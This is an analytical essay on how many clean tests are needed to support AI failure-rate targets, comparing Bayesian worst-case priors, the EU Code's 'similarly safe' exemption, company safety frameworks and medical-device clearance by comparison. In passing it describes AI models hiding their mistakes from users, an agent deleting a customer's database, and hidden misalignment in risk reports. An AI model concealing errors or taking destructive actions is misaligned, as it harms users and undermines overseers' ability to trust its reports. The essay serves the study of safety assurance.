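The calculation is easier in odds. The odds that the model meets the target start at t to 1 − t, and each clean test multiplies them by (1 − e)/(1 − p). With a target rate p of 1 in 1,000 and a believed rate e of 1 in 10,000, the multiplier is 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, so it takes about 770 clean tests to double the odds.

Ninety-five percent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is 50 percent sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 starts at even odds and needs 3,270 clean tests to reach that level. One who is 90 percent sure starts at 9 to 1 and needs 830, and one who is 95 percent sure needs none.

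The 50 percent belief requires more tests than the 2,995 of the classical method, which needs no stated belief, because the worst-case count limits the probability that this particular model is bad and the classical count does not. In this example, a belief reduces testing only if it is stronger than about 56 percent. A developer allowed to choose between the methods would use the classical count below that point and its belief above it, so a regulator would need to set the method in advance.

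The 830 tests also provide only a small part of the final assurance. They raise the odds by a factor of 2.1, from 9:1 to 19:1. A model whose failure rate is just above the target would pass all of them 44 percent of the time.

### What a smooth curve adds

Suppose the assessor instead follows the auditors and fits a Beta(1, b) distribution to the same statement. For a 50 percent belief, b has to satisfy 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^b = 0.5, which gives b = 6,931. Ninety-five percent confidence in the target requires b + n to reach only 2,995, so the assessor needs no tests. For a 90 percent belief, b is about 23,000, and the assessor again needs none.

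| Belief, before testing, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests needed with Beta(1, b) | Clean tests needed in the worst case | Chance that a model failing 1 use in 500 passes the worst-case number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,941 | 5,710 | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0 | 3,270 | 0.14% |
| 90% | 0 | 830 | 19% |
| 95% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The assessor in the second row said only that the failure rate was as likely as not to be 1 in 10,000 or lower. The curve fitted to that belief implies 99.9 percent certainty that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, because it puts almost all of the other 50 percent between those two rates. The failure rate may well lie there, but the assessor gave no evidence that it does. With this family of curves, even a 26 percent belief that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower is enough to eliminate testing. All of the reduction in testing in that row comes from the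 shape of the curve, which nobody defended.

A curve chosen for convenience does little harm when there are plenty of failures to correct it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that safety engineers have few or no failures to work with, which makes the use of any particular family of curves questionable.

A prior meant to express ignorance can be just as misleading. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) consider an assessor who thinks a program may have no faults and spreads the remaining probability evenly over failure rates from 0 to 1. Although this prior looks pessimistic, a few clean tests remove nearly all the doubt, because a faulty program would be expected to fail half the time, and a program that bad fails almost at once. In the running example,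 an assessor who gives a fault-free model a probability of 50 percent and spreads the rest evenly would be 95 percent sure that the model meets the target after 18 clean tests. If the assessor instead put the rest on a failure rate just above the target, reaching the same confidence would take 2,943 clean tests.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure the same effect from the other direction. Their "collection" contains one inference problem for each prior that agrees with what the assessor has stated. The paper gives a general solution for the worst of these priors when the assessor has stated probabilities for any number of failure-rate ranges. In one example, the software must have a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 demands, which takes 4,602 clean tests with a uniform prior. Salako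 and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges: failure rates below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior that agrees with these probabilities requires 46,861 tests. Across the requirements and dividing points they tried, the worst prior required between about 39,000 and 52,000 clean tests, while the uniform prior always required 4,602.

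The result also gives an assessor an honest way to reduce testing. Each further statement that the assessor can support lowers the number of tests required, because the worst case approaches the answer from the complete prior as the stated ranges become finer. The assessor who is 50 percent sure of 1 in 10,000 needs 3,270 tests, but only 1,007 if there is also evidence for being 90 percent sure of 1 in 2,000.

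### Autonomous vehicles

The best-known application of the method is to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. A widely cited RAND Corporation study used classical statistics to calculate that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers.

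Zhao and colleagues repeat the calculation for a company that aims to make its self-driving cars a hundred times safer than human drivers and has some confidence, before any road testing, that it has succeeded.

| Method | Belief that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (RAND) | none stated | 275 million |
| Worst case | 90% | 69 million |
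| Worst case | 10% | 476 million |

A strong belief therefore saves three-quarters of the driving, and a weak one nearly doubles it. The paper also gives an example for vehicles with easier targets, such as those on farms and industrial sites, in which the target is 1 in 1,000 and the company is 90 percent sure of 1 in 10,000. These are the same figures as in the running example, and they give the same answer, fewer than 1,000 clean miles. But the company can never support a rate lower than the one it stated a belief about, however far the vehicles drive, because it has given no reason to expect a lower one.

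The saving disappears if there is an accident. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one fatality, supporting a rate of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles takes 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion in the worst case with a 90 percent belief. With 43 fatalities and a target 20 percent better than human drivers, the figures are 6.4 billion and 78.9 billion.

The worst case changes once a failure has occurred. The most damaging assumption is then that a car that met its goal would be almost perfect. Such a car would almost never fail, so the accident is strong evidence that the car did not meet its goal. The company therefore has to state the best failure rate a car could possibly have. Zhao and colleagues use one fatality per million billion miles, on the grounds that tyres and engines can always fail. In the running example, an assessor with a 90 percent belief who sees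 one failure needs about 7,660 tests instead of 830 if the best possible failure rate is 1 in a million, and about 14,600 if it is 1 in a billion. The classical plan that allows one failure needs 4,742. A developer that relies on a strong belief therefore needs far fewer tests than the classical plan while none fail, but far more after the first failure. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, because engineers do withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails.

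Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90 percent could rest on separate safety subsystems rather than on the car's machine learning. These subsystems have a simple job, such as stopping the car, and engineers can verify them by conventional methods. An AI developer can sometimes do the same. If an agent has no permission to delete a customer's database, the developer can inspect the permission system and defend a strong belief that the agent won't delete it, without trusting the model. No comparable barrier stops a model from writing instructions for making a poison, since the filters that check for such text are usually learned models too.

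A company might prefer to base its prior belief on a record of improvement. Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report *disengagements*, in which control passes to the human supervisor because the automation fails or the supervisor steps in. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight statistical models to 51 months of reports from Waymo, with 528 disengagements. Most of the models' forecasts were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic, though correcting them for past errors removed much of the bias. Zhao and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but not to judge safety. A trend of improvement does not mean that every update is an improvement, and a forecast does not reflect a bad update until the next failure. The 2020 paper adds that a forecast could supply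 the prior belief if predictions made with 99 percent confidence had proved right about 99 percent of the time, which researchers have rarely checked.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

All these calculations treat the tests as independent. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is unsure of this, first in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and then, with weaker assumptions about the prior, in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). They add one quantity to the model, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If it is higher than the overall failure rate, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. The assessor states a probability that the tests are correlated in this way, then calculates the worst case as before.

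Unless the software may be entirely free of faults, any doubt about whether the tests are independent, however small, means that clean tests eventually reduce the assessor's confidence. The worst case consistent with that doubt is a system whose failure rate is just above the target and whose tests are perfectly correlated, so that if the first test succeeds, all the others do too. Such a system is likely to produce a long clean series, whereas a good system that fails once in 10,000 uses should have failed at some point in 50,000 tests. As the series grows, a problem with the tests becomes the better explanation for the clean results.

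In the running example, an assessor might be 90 percent sure of 1 in 10,000 and give correlated tests a 1 percent probability.

| Clean tests | Worst-case confidence that the model meets the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| about 1,010 | 95% |
| about 4,400 | 98.1% (the highest it reaches) |
| about 15,600 | 95% |
| about 45,000 | 50% |

If the developer stops early, the doubt adds only about 180 tests to the original 830. With a doubt of 5 percent, however, confidence peaks below 93 percent after about 2,200 tests, so the assessor can never reach 95 percent this way. In an example from Salako and Zhao with 100,000 clean tests, a doubt of 0.35 percent raises the failure rate that the assessor can rule out at 99 percent confidence from 4.7 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

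Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, and the decline also depends on placing every good model at exactly 1 in 10,000. If an assessor could defend some probability of much lower rates, confidence would fall later and less far. But some ordinary testing problems resemble the worst case. Salako and Zhao mention test inputs that happen to be easy, a test generator that never produces the inputs on which the software fails, and a checker that misses failures. For a language model, such a checker would be a grader that does not recognise the failure it is supposed to find. It would report a clean result however many tests the developer ran, so a very long series of clean results should raise doubts about the grader.

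More tests of the same kind cannot settle such a doubt. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to get other evidence before testing begins. For a developer, this could mean planting known failures among the outputs to see whether the grader flags them. A few real failures would also help, since they show that the tests can detect failures. In the worst-case calculation, confidence can then rise towards certainty as clean tests accumulate, if the initial doubt about correlation was small, but this takes many more tests. The other exception is software simple enough to be perfect, such as some reactor protection systems, because perfection could always explain a long run without failures. Salako and Zhao say that assessors cannot claim perfection for vehicle software built on machine learning, and the same is true of language models.

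### Whether anyone holds the worst-case prior

One objection is that nobody believes the prior that produces these numbers. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses does not think that the rate must otherwise be exactly 1.001 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves. They note that an expert who watched a system work perfectly for years would come to believe in a lower and lower failure rate, while the worst case in their analysis can never go below the rate first stated. They consider this too conservative to represent what the expert thinks.

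They offer two solutions. The expert could add a second statement about an even lower rate, but people are poor at judging very small probabilities. Or the expert could assign some probability to the system having no faults. They think engineers would find this easier to argue for, because a simple design and a formal proof of correctness are evidence for it. Neither solution is much use for a large language model, which has no simple design to inspect.

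Salako and Muhammad reply more generally that the assessor's belief consists only of the stated probabilities. The worst-case prior is only a device for finding the lowest confidence compatible with them. An assessor who finds the result absurd, they argue, must know something that the stated probabilities leave out, and can add it along with the evidence. This is a good answer when one party has to convince another, because a regulator who reads that a developer is at least 95 percent sure does not have to wonder how much of that figure depends on the curve chosen for the prior.

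It is a weaker answer for a developer deciding for itself. The worst case is a bound, and treating it as a best estimate can mean running thousands of tests to rule out a possibility that nobody considers likely. If tests are expensive, the developer might spend its testing budget on the wrong model.

The worst case also depends on the question. The 830 clean tests give the assessor with a 90 percent belief 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the assessor instead wants the probability that the next use fails to be below 1 in 1,000, as in the Sizewell calculation, 44 clean tests are enough. The two requirements sound alike, and a developer could choose the easier one after seeing how much testing it could do. Zhao and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which an assessor takes the worst prior for one question and uses it for the other. The result looks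 cautious but is too optimistic, so an assessor has to fix the question first and then find the worst case for it.

### Where the key number comes from

The method removes the undefended curve, but its result depends heavily on t, the probability the assessor claims to be able to defend. In the running example, raising t from 80 to 90 percent reduces the requirement from 1,731 tests to 830, and raising it to 95 percent reduces the requirement to zero. Few people could say why their confidence was 95 percent rather than 90. Unlike the auditing standards, the formula sets no minimum amount of direct testing to limit the damage if the belief is wrong.

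Bishop and colleagues, who are among the method's developers, say that it is hard to get even one or two reliable probabilities from an expert. Strigini and Povyakalo, also developers of the method, add that people judge probabilities well only where they make many predictions and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. They say that experts on critical software have seldom had this experience. They think a defensible number could come from an organisation's record of similar products that proved free of faults, or from checking methods known to catch a high proportion of faults. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop the first approach, using the operating experience of earlier systems. But in 2019 Zhao and colleagues wrote that supporting beliefs strong enough for the safety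 levels now wanted of autonomous vehicles "remains an unsolved problem".

Part of the British nuclear industry's answer, after Sizewell B, was to require independent checks in its safety principles. A team independent of the supplier had to check the finished software and how it was produced, and the test programme had to be independently assessed. Someone other than the supplier has then examined the evidence for t, but this does not turn that evidence into a percentage.

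A developer can turn its track record into a percentage, but the percentage it can defend is lower than it might hope. Suppose it has released eight earlier models by the same process, and all eight proved to fail less than once in 10,000 uses. Establishing this takes about 30,000 clean and properly graded uses of each model. If the developer starts with a uniform prior over the share of its models that are this good, the probability that the ninth will be is 9 in 10, and that model would need 830 clean tests. But the uniform prior is another curve the developer has not defended. Without it, eight successes out of eight show, with 95 percent confidence, only that at least 69 percent of the models produced by this process are this good. A developer that took 69 percent as its belief would need about 2,390 clean tests, roughly 600 fewer than with no record.

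## The case for lighter testing of models that resemble one already assessed

Auditors and safety engineers quantify a belief about a product before they let it reduce testing. The current rules for the most advanced AI models let a developer leave out part of the testing if it argues that a new model is close to one it has already assessed. The developer doesn't have to state how probable it is that the new model is safe.

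The fullest version of this rule is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and when it came out its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Developers who sign the Code must assess "systemic risks", which always include large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

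The Code gives two grounds for a lighter assessment: scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and developers "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate". Neither ground requires a probability estimate. Even in a full assessment, a developer may describe a risk as "moderate" instead of giving a probability distribution.

### The rule in the EU Code

A developer first needs a *safe reference model*, an earlier model whose risks count as acceptable. The developer must know this model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards well. Under the Code, a developer is presumed to have this knowledge of any model it built itself. The developer must also have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. Finally, the reference model must either have been through the full assessment, with a report delivered to the AI Office (the Commission body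 that supervises these models), or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter.

A new model is then "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- After working through the ways the new model could cause harm, the developer foresees none that differs materially from those of the reference model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general capability and of capability relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
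- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has risen.

Because measurements are imperfect and the developer may not know everything about the reference model, the Code requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" but does not specify how wide.

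| Duty | Usual rule | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outside experts before release | Required, unless the developer searches and finds nobody qualified | Waived |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Required | Waived |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
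| Published summary of the model's report | Required where it is needed to assess or reduce risk | Waived |

The developer must still run its own evaluations, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model that explains why the reference model qualifies and how the new model meets the conditions.

The Code's exemption therefore removes outside checks but keeps the developer's own. The developer decides that its model is similar enough, and that decision removes the outside evaluator who might have disagreed. Auditing standards, by contrast, don't let a client's own assurances reduce the sample an auditor tests.

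Two of the three conditions also depend on what the developer foresees or knows. A company that looks hard for differences between its models is more likely than one that hardly looks to find a difference that disqualifies the new model from lighter testing. The safety margin and the requirement to identify risks first limit this problem but don't remove it.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence gives the developer reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model that the newer model resembles closely enough, or to complete the steps it skipped for the newer model. Under the Code, the developer does not automatically have to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, but it must still act if it finds that model's risks unacceptable.

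### How much a resemblance has to prove

The Code sets no minimum number of tests, so its exemption cannot be expressed as an equivalent prior sample. The running example still shows how sure a developer would have to be that the new model resembles the reference model. Suppose the developer started with a uniform prior and, after 2,994 clean tests, is 95 percent sure that the reference model meets the target. The developer is also 90 percent sure that the new model is no worse, but has no defensible claim about the new model if that belief is wrong. If the two judgements are independent, the developer can be only about 86 percent sure (0.95 × 0.90) that the new model meets the target.

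More tests of the reference model cannot close this gap, because even complete certainty about that model would leave the developer only 90 percent sure of the new one. A developer who is 97 percent sure of the resemblance can reach 95 percent confidence in the new model, but the reference model then needs about 3,880 clean tests instead of 2,994. Developers could therefore add a safety margin by testing a model more heavily than its own release requires if they plan to use it as a reference.

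Light benchmarks give a developer little reason to be 97 percent sure that a new model is no more capable than the reference model. Suppose both models answer the same 500 questions and the reference model gets 80 percent right. If the two models' errors are independent, the new model has to score about four points lower before the developer can be even 95 percent confident. If the scores are equal, the real difference could still be several points in either direction.

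A bigger weakness is that benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, whereas many failures depend on what it tends to do. This matters little for some risks. A model that cannot work out how to make a nerve agent will not explain it even once in a million conversations, so a low score on a good chemistry test is strong evidence about every use of the model. It is stronger evidence than thousands of safe replies from a model that could give the answer but usually refuses.

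Capability provides no such ceiling for a model that can cause the harm but seldom does. Two models can score the same in programming even though one hides its mistakes from users ten times as often. If both do so rarely, a few hundred benchmark questions are too few to establish the difference. Lower capability may even mean more accidents, since an agent may delete a customer's database because it misunderstood the task. The third condition covers only known differences in tendencies, and a developer can learn about rare tendencies only from extensive testing or use.

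The argument from resemblance is therefore much better for the misuse of dangerous knowledge than for loss of control. The Code applies the rule to one risk at a time, so a developer could use it for misuse but not for loss of control. However, the rule does not require stronger evidence for loss of control.

### Unassessed references and chains of references

Models that were already on the market when the chapter was published can serve as references without having completed the Code's full assessment. The cut-off was in July 2025, when the EU published the finalised Code (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). A developer could therefore exempt a new model from outside evaluation because it resembles one that never had an outside evaluation under the Code.

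Public use partly makes up for this. People have used the mid-2025 models so heavily that they would have noticed any frequent and visible harm by now. The best current models are also far more capable than those, so they cannot meet the benchmark condition by comparison with them. The gap in the rule now matters mainly for smaller and cheaper models. These may have many users, and their developer may have trained them quite differently from the older model used for comparison.

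Small differences can also accumulate when each model serves as the reference for the next. Suppose the original model fails once in 2,000 uses, and each successor fails 15 percent more often than the one before. Each increase is small, but the fifth successor fails more than once in 1,000 uses and misses the target. The developer would need about 1.2 million graded uses of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a single 15 percent increase. Comparing the fifth successor directly with the original would take only about 37,000 graded uses of each for the same chance of detection, because the failure rate has doubled.

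The Code does not clearly prevent such chains. A reference model released after the cut-off must have completed the "full" assessment. Elsewhere the Code refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which suggests that a model with an exemption has not completed it and cannot be a reference. But a developer could argue that its model completed everything the Code required of it. The AI Office could settle this with guidance that every comparison must go back to a model that outsiders have evaluated.

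### What triggers a full assessment at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the leading developers' frameworks for severe risks, all provide for less work on a model that adds little to what the company has already assessed.

| Framework | What triggers the fuller assessment | What a similar model gets | When outsiders take part |
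|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Public release of a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks the company has publicly analysed | Coverage in a general risk report every three to six months, usually together with similar models | Review is compulsory if a heavily redacted report covers models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, or if the company's oversight trust requests it |
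| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Release of any frontier model, which gets automated tests, followed by "deep dives" such as expert probing if the company's safety advisers want more evidence | No required tests for incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one), unless capability rises unexpectedly | When OpenAI judges that a release needs deeper testing and suitable outsiders are available |
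| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | First external release of a new frontier model | A check for material changes in capability, with a full assessment only if a change could undermine the earlier case for acceptable risk | Where Google considers it appropriate |

The three companies set out their duties differently, but all of them require new work mainly when a model's capability rises. A model that was no more capable than its predecessor but misbehaved more often might not trigger a fuller assessment at any of them. OpenAI also reassesses a model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. Anthropic has a separate trigger for models it uses internally that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

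OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because frequent releases have made it impractical to study each one in depth. But its exception for unexpected gains is hard to apply because the company has to run some test to discover a gain. Google deals with this by running its lighter check after a round of further training. The check covers a version's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and sometimes includes short tests for dangerous capabilities. Google also compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, which prevents small changes from building up unnoticed, as they could if each version were compared only with the one before it.

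In all three cases, the company mostly decides for itself whether a model is similar enough. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that version an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the capability level at which Anthropic must seek outside review "a very high bar". Anthropic says it is working towards making such reviews a regular practice.

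These frameworks change often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework, but in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds. Proportionality can mean more testing as well as less. After additional evaluations, OpenAI classified its Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which requires stronger safeguards.

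The EU exemption already appears in company policy. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section on it in a template for company frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company complies with the new laws, applies the exemption to the company's six-monthly reports. It also slightly relaxes another exception, under which the Code excuses a developer from an update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed and omits the other two conditions. A change in behaviour without a change in ability could therefore fall outside the six-monthly update, although OpenAI promises a new report whenever the case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined.

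### Three models that received less scrutiny

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 as an incremental improvement on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, called for risk governance to be "proportional". According to the system card addendum for Opus 4.1, a comprehensive assessment was necessary only if a model was "notably more capable". That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in efficiency, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. Opus 4.1 met neither criterion. Anthropic still ran a range of safety tests and published the results, so the exemption reduced testing but did not eliminate it. The current policy has dropped these numerical thresholds and relies on a judgement that a model is "significantly" more capable, which is harder for outsiders to dispute.

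OpenAI went further with GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. The security company SplxAI then ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than the older GPT-4o. This was one company's test, and it covered ordinary misbehaviour rather than catastrophic risk, but comparing models' capabilities tends to miss this sort of difference. In May, OpenAI added results for GPT-4.1 to a public page of safety evaluations.

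Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a more recent example. Its chapter on misalignment concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and one called Model 2, and gives all the others about a page. Anthropic offers four grounds for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models the report covers. One is experience with earlier Anthropic models. The other three concern deliberately flawed training experiments, the training of these particular models, and direct tests of their alignment. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models' tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

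This expresses a prior with the word "unlikely" instead of the percentage that a safety engineer would have to defend, so readers can't calculate how many tests the prior could replace. They can at least see which evidence came from earlier models and which came from the new ones, a distinction Derks wants auditors to make.

### Medical devices cleared by comparison

American regulators have cleared medical devices on the basis of resemblance since 1976. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can sell a device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics as the predicate. If the characteristics differ, they must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer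 must provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most of the highest-risk devices need premarket approval instead, which usually requires clinical trials. According to the Supreme Court in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), review took an average of 20 hours for a 510(k) submission and 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

As in the EU Code, products that predated the rule could serve as references without an assessment. Manufacturers could also use one cleared device as the predicate for another, so chains of predicates formed. The best-known example is the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, in which a metal ball turned inside a metal cup. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial. The metal surfaces shed particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled its ASR implants in 2010, when about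 93,000 people worldwide had received one. In a British registry, about 13 percent of ASR XL patients needed another operation within five years.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the oldest were metal-on-metal hips that had gone out of use because they failed too often. Each comparison in the chain could look reasonable even though the last device differed greatly from the first, and nobody had to show that the first was safe. In 2016 the FDA stopped allowing metal-on-metal total hip replacements to use the 510(k) route and required premarket approval instead.

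The recall figures are less clear evidence than the hip case. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA saw a risk of serious injury or death. Eighty of the devices, or 71 percent, had come through the 510(k) route, and 21 had received premarket approval. But far more devices take the 510(k) route, so they can be expected to account for a large share of recalls. Ralph Hall, then a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calculated that over 99.5 percent of the 510(k) submissions in his study of the same period did not lead to a recall of this severity. He also found that many recalls involved problems that arose after release, such as manufacturing errors, which a longer review would not have prevented.

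Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, examined whether medical devices cleared by comparison with an earlier device, called a predicate, inherit its faults. They identified the predicates of 127 devices that had been subject to the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127, 56 (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a recall of the same class, a much higher share than among matched devices without such a recall. This shows that a fault in a predicate is a warning about the devices cleared by comparison with it. It does not prove that this route to clearance caused the failures, since some types of device are riskier than others.

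The EU Code handles that warning better than the American law does. A manufacturer's voluntary recall of a predicate does not by itself cancel the clearance of later devices, whereas an AI developer whose reference model loses that status has six months to find a new one or finish the skipped work. The Code also requires the developer to know the reference model in detail, while a device manufacturer may rely on a competitor's product. But surgeons can see when a hip implant has failed, and registries can count the failures. If an AI model occasionally helps someone plan an attack or conceals an error, its developer may never find out, and the model would keep its status as a reference.

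### Why defenders still prefer comparison

One argument for lighter testing is that good evaluators are scarce. The European Commission suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, roughly a calendar month, and its Code provides for cases where developers can't find a qualified outside evaluator. If a company released a slightly revised model every month, an outside team that evaluated each one would have no time for anything else. That team would probably prevent more harm by studying a new type of agent than by examining the sixth version of a familiar chatbot.

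Full testing of every revision could also make users less safe. When a developer discovers that people can trick its model into giving dangerous instructions, the old model usually stays in use until the corrected one is ready. A month of outside evaluation would keep the flawed model in use for longer. This argument is convincing for a narrow repair, especially one that only adds a safeguard. It is weaker for a general upgrade that the developer wants to sell, because delaying the upgrade mainly costs revenue.

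Defenders can add that a percentage may be falsely precise. Developers can seldom justify an exact figure, but they can list what they changed and publish the benchmark scores, and others can check both. However, no one records whether a judgement of "similarly safe" was correct, and the exemption removes the outside evaluation that could have shown it to be mistaken.

A regulator could create such a record by having outsiders fully evaluate a random sample of exempted models. The record would grow slowly. If ten evaluations found no mistaken exemptions, the regulator could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 26 percent of exemptions were mistaken. Getting that figure below 5 percent would take 59 evaluations with the same result, and the chapter's chairs assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

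## The case for deciding on test results alone, and how far such tests can reach

An auditor's prior, a safety engineer's defended probability and a finding that two models are similar all let a developer run fewer tests because of something it believes. On the strictest view, no such belief should count, because a developer that profits from the release has a reason to overstate its confidence. Drug regulators come close to this position, since a company has to show in trials that its drug works, however certain it already is.

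Under the strict view, developers can use their beliefs only to decide where to run extra tests. A developer that suspects its model gives worse medical advice in Welsh can test it more heavily in Welsh. But the 2,995 clean tests that support a target of 1 in 1,000 must still come from the whole stated range of uses, because a developer that chose them itself could choose easy ones.

### Making a bad product unprofitable to submit

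Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. A company can pay $10 million to put a drug through a clinical trial. An ineffective drug has a 5 percent chance of passing, and an effective one has an 80 percent chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective can expect only $5 million back from its $10 million, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected return rises to $50 million and the company applies. If companies then applied with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of the approved drugs would be ineffective. The regulator can deter these companies again by making the trial so strict that an ineffective drug has only a 0.5 percent chance of passing.

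Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, had already derived the general rule that the chance of a bad product passing must be lower than the cost of the trial divided by the benefit of approval. A regulator can apply this rule without any view about how many products are good. In the worst case, every potential applicant has a bad product. Under the rule, none of them applies, so the regulator approves nothing harmful, and no other rule can guarantee a better result.

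The threshold is lower when more money is at stake. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts it at around 15 percent for an average drug in final-stage trials. Lecture slides by Tetenov (2017), *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, put it at 2.7 percent for a drug in the top tenth by sales. If approval depended on a single trial, the conventional 5 percent standard would deter the maker of a useless average drug, but not the maker of a useless drug with sales in the top tenth.

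For an AI release, 95 percent confidence is far too low a standard to deter developers from submitting models they know are unsafe. Suppose the release is worth $100 million, each test costs $1, and the developer knows that its model fails just over once in 1,000 uses. The model has almost a 5 percent chance of passing 2,995 tests, so the developer spends about $3,000 for an expected return of about $5 million. To make the attempt unprofitable, the regulator would have to require about 9,300 clean tests, or 11,500 if the developer can stop paying at the first failure. That is only three or four times the number required for 95 percent confidence, because the chance of passing shrinks exponentially with the number of tests.

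Bates and colleagues also consider approvals that cap a company's profit, with a higher cap for stronger evidence. A bad product is then unprofitable as long as its expected cap is no more than the cost of the trial. In the AI example, 2,995 clean tests would justify a cap of twenty times what the tests cost, or about $60,000. The cap would then roughly double with every 700 additional clean tests. A regulator could use this scheme to permit a small release early and a full one later.

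### What the incentive argument leaves open

Tetenov's rule suits a regulator that expects a great many bad products. Tetenov defends this pessimism by pointing out that anyone could propose thousands of useless education reforms. A regulator that knew the mix of good and bad applicants would always set a lower bar than the one that deters all the bad ones, accepting a few slightly harmful products to get more good ones. But regulators can rarely learn the mix, because they never see the applicants they deter.

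A flood of submissions is less plausible for advanced AI because few companies can train such a model, and they spend heavily on it before testing begins. But a company can cheaply produce many variants of one model and submit them until one passes. Tetenov notes that repeated attempts are unprofitable if a single attempt is, but this protects the regulator only if the developer pays the full cost of every test.

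Deterrence also depends on what a company believes about its product. Tetenov extends the result from companies that know their product is bad to companies that are unsure, but a developer that sincerely and wrongly believes its model is safe expects to pass and will apply anyway. A strict test is still useful against such a developer because it is unlikely to pass an unsafe model, but that is the public's only protection.

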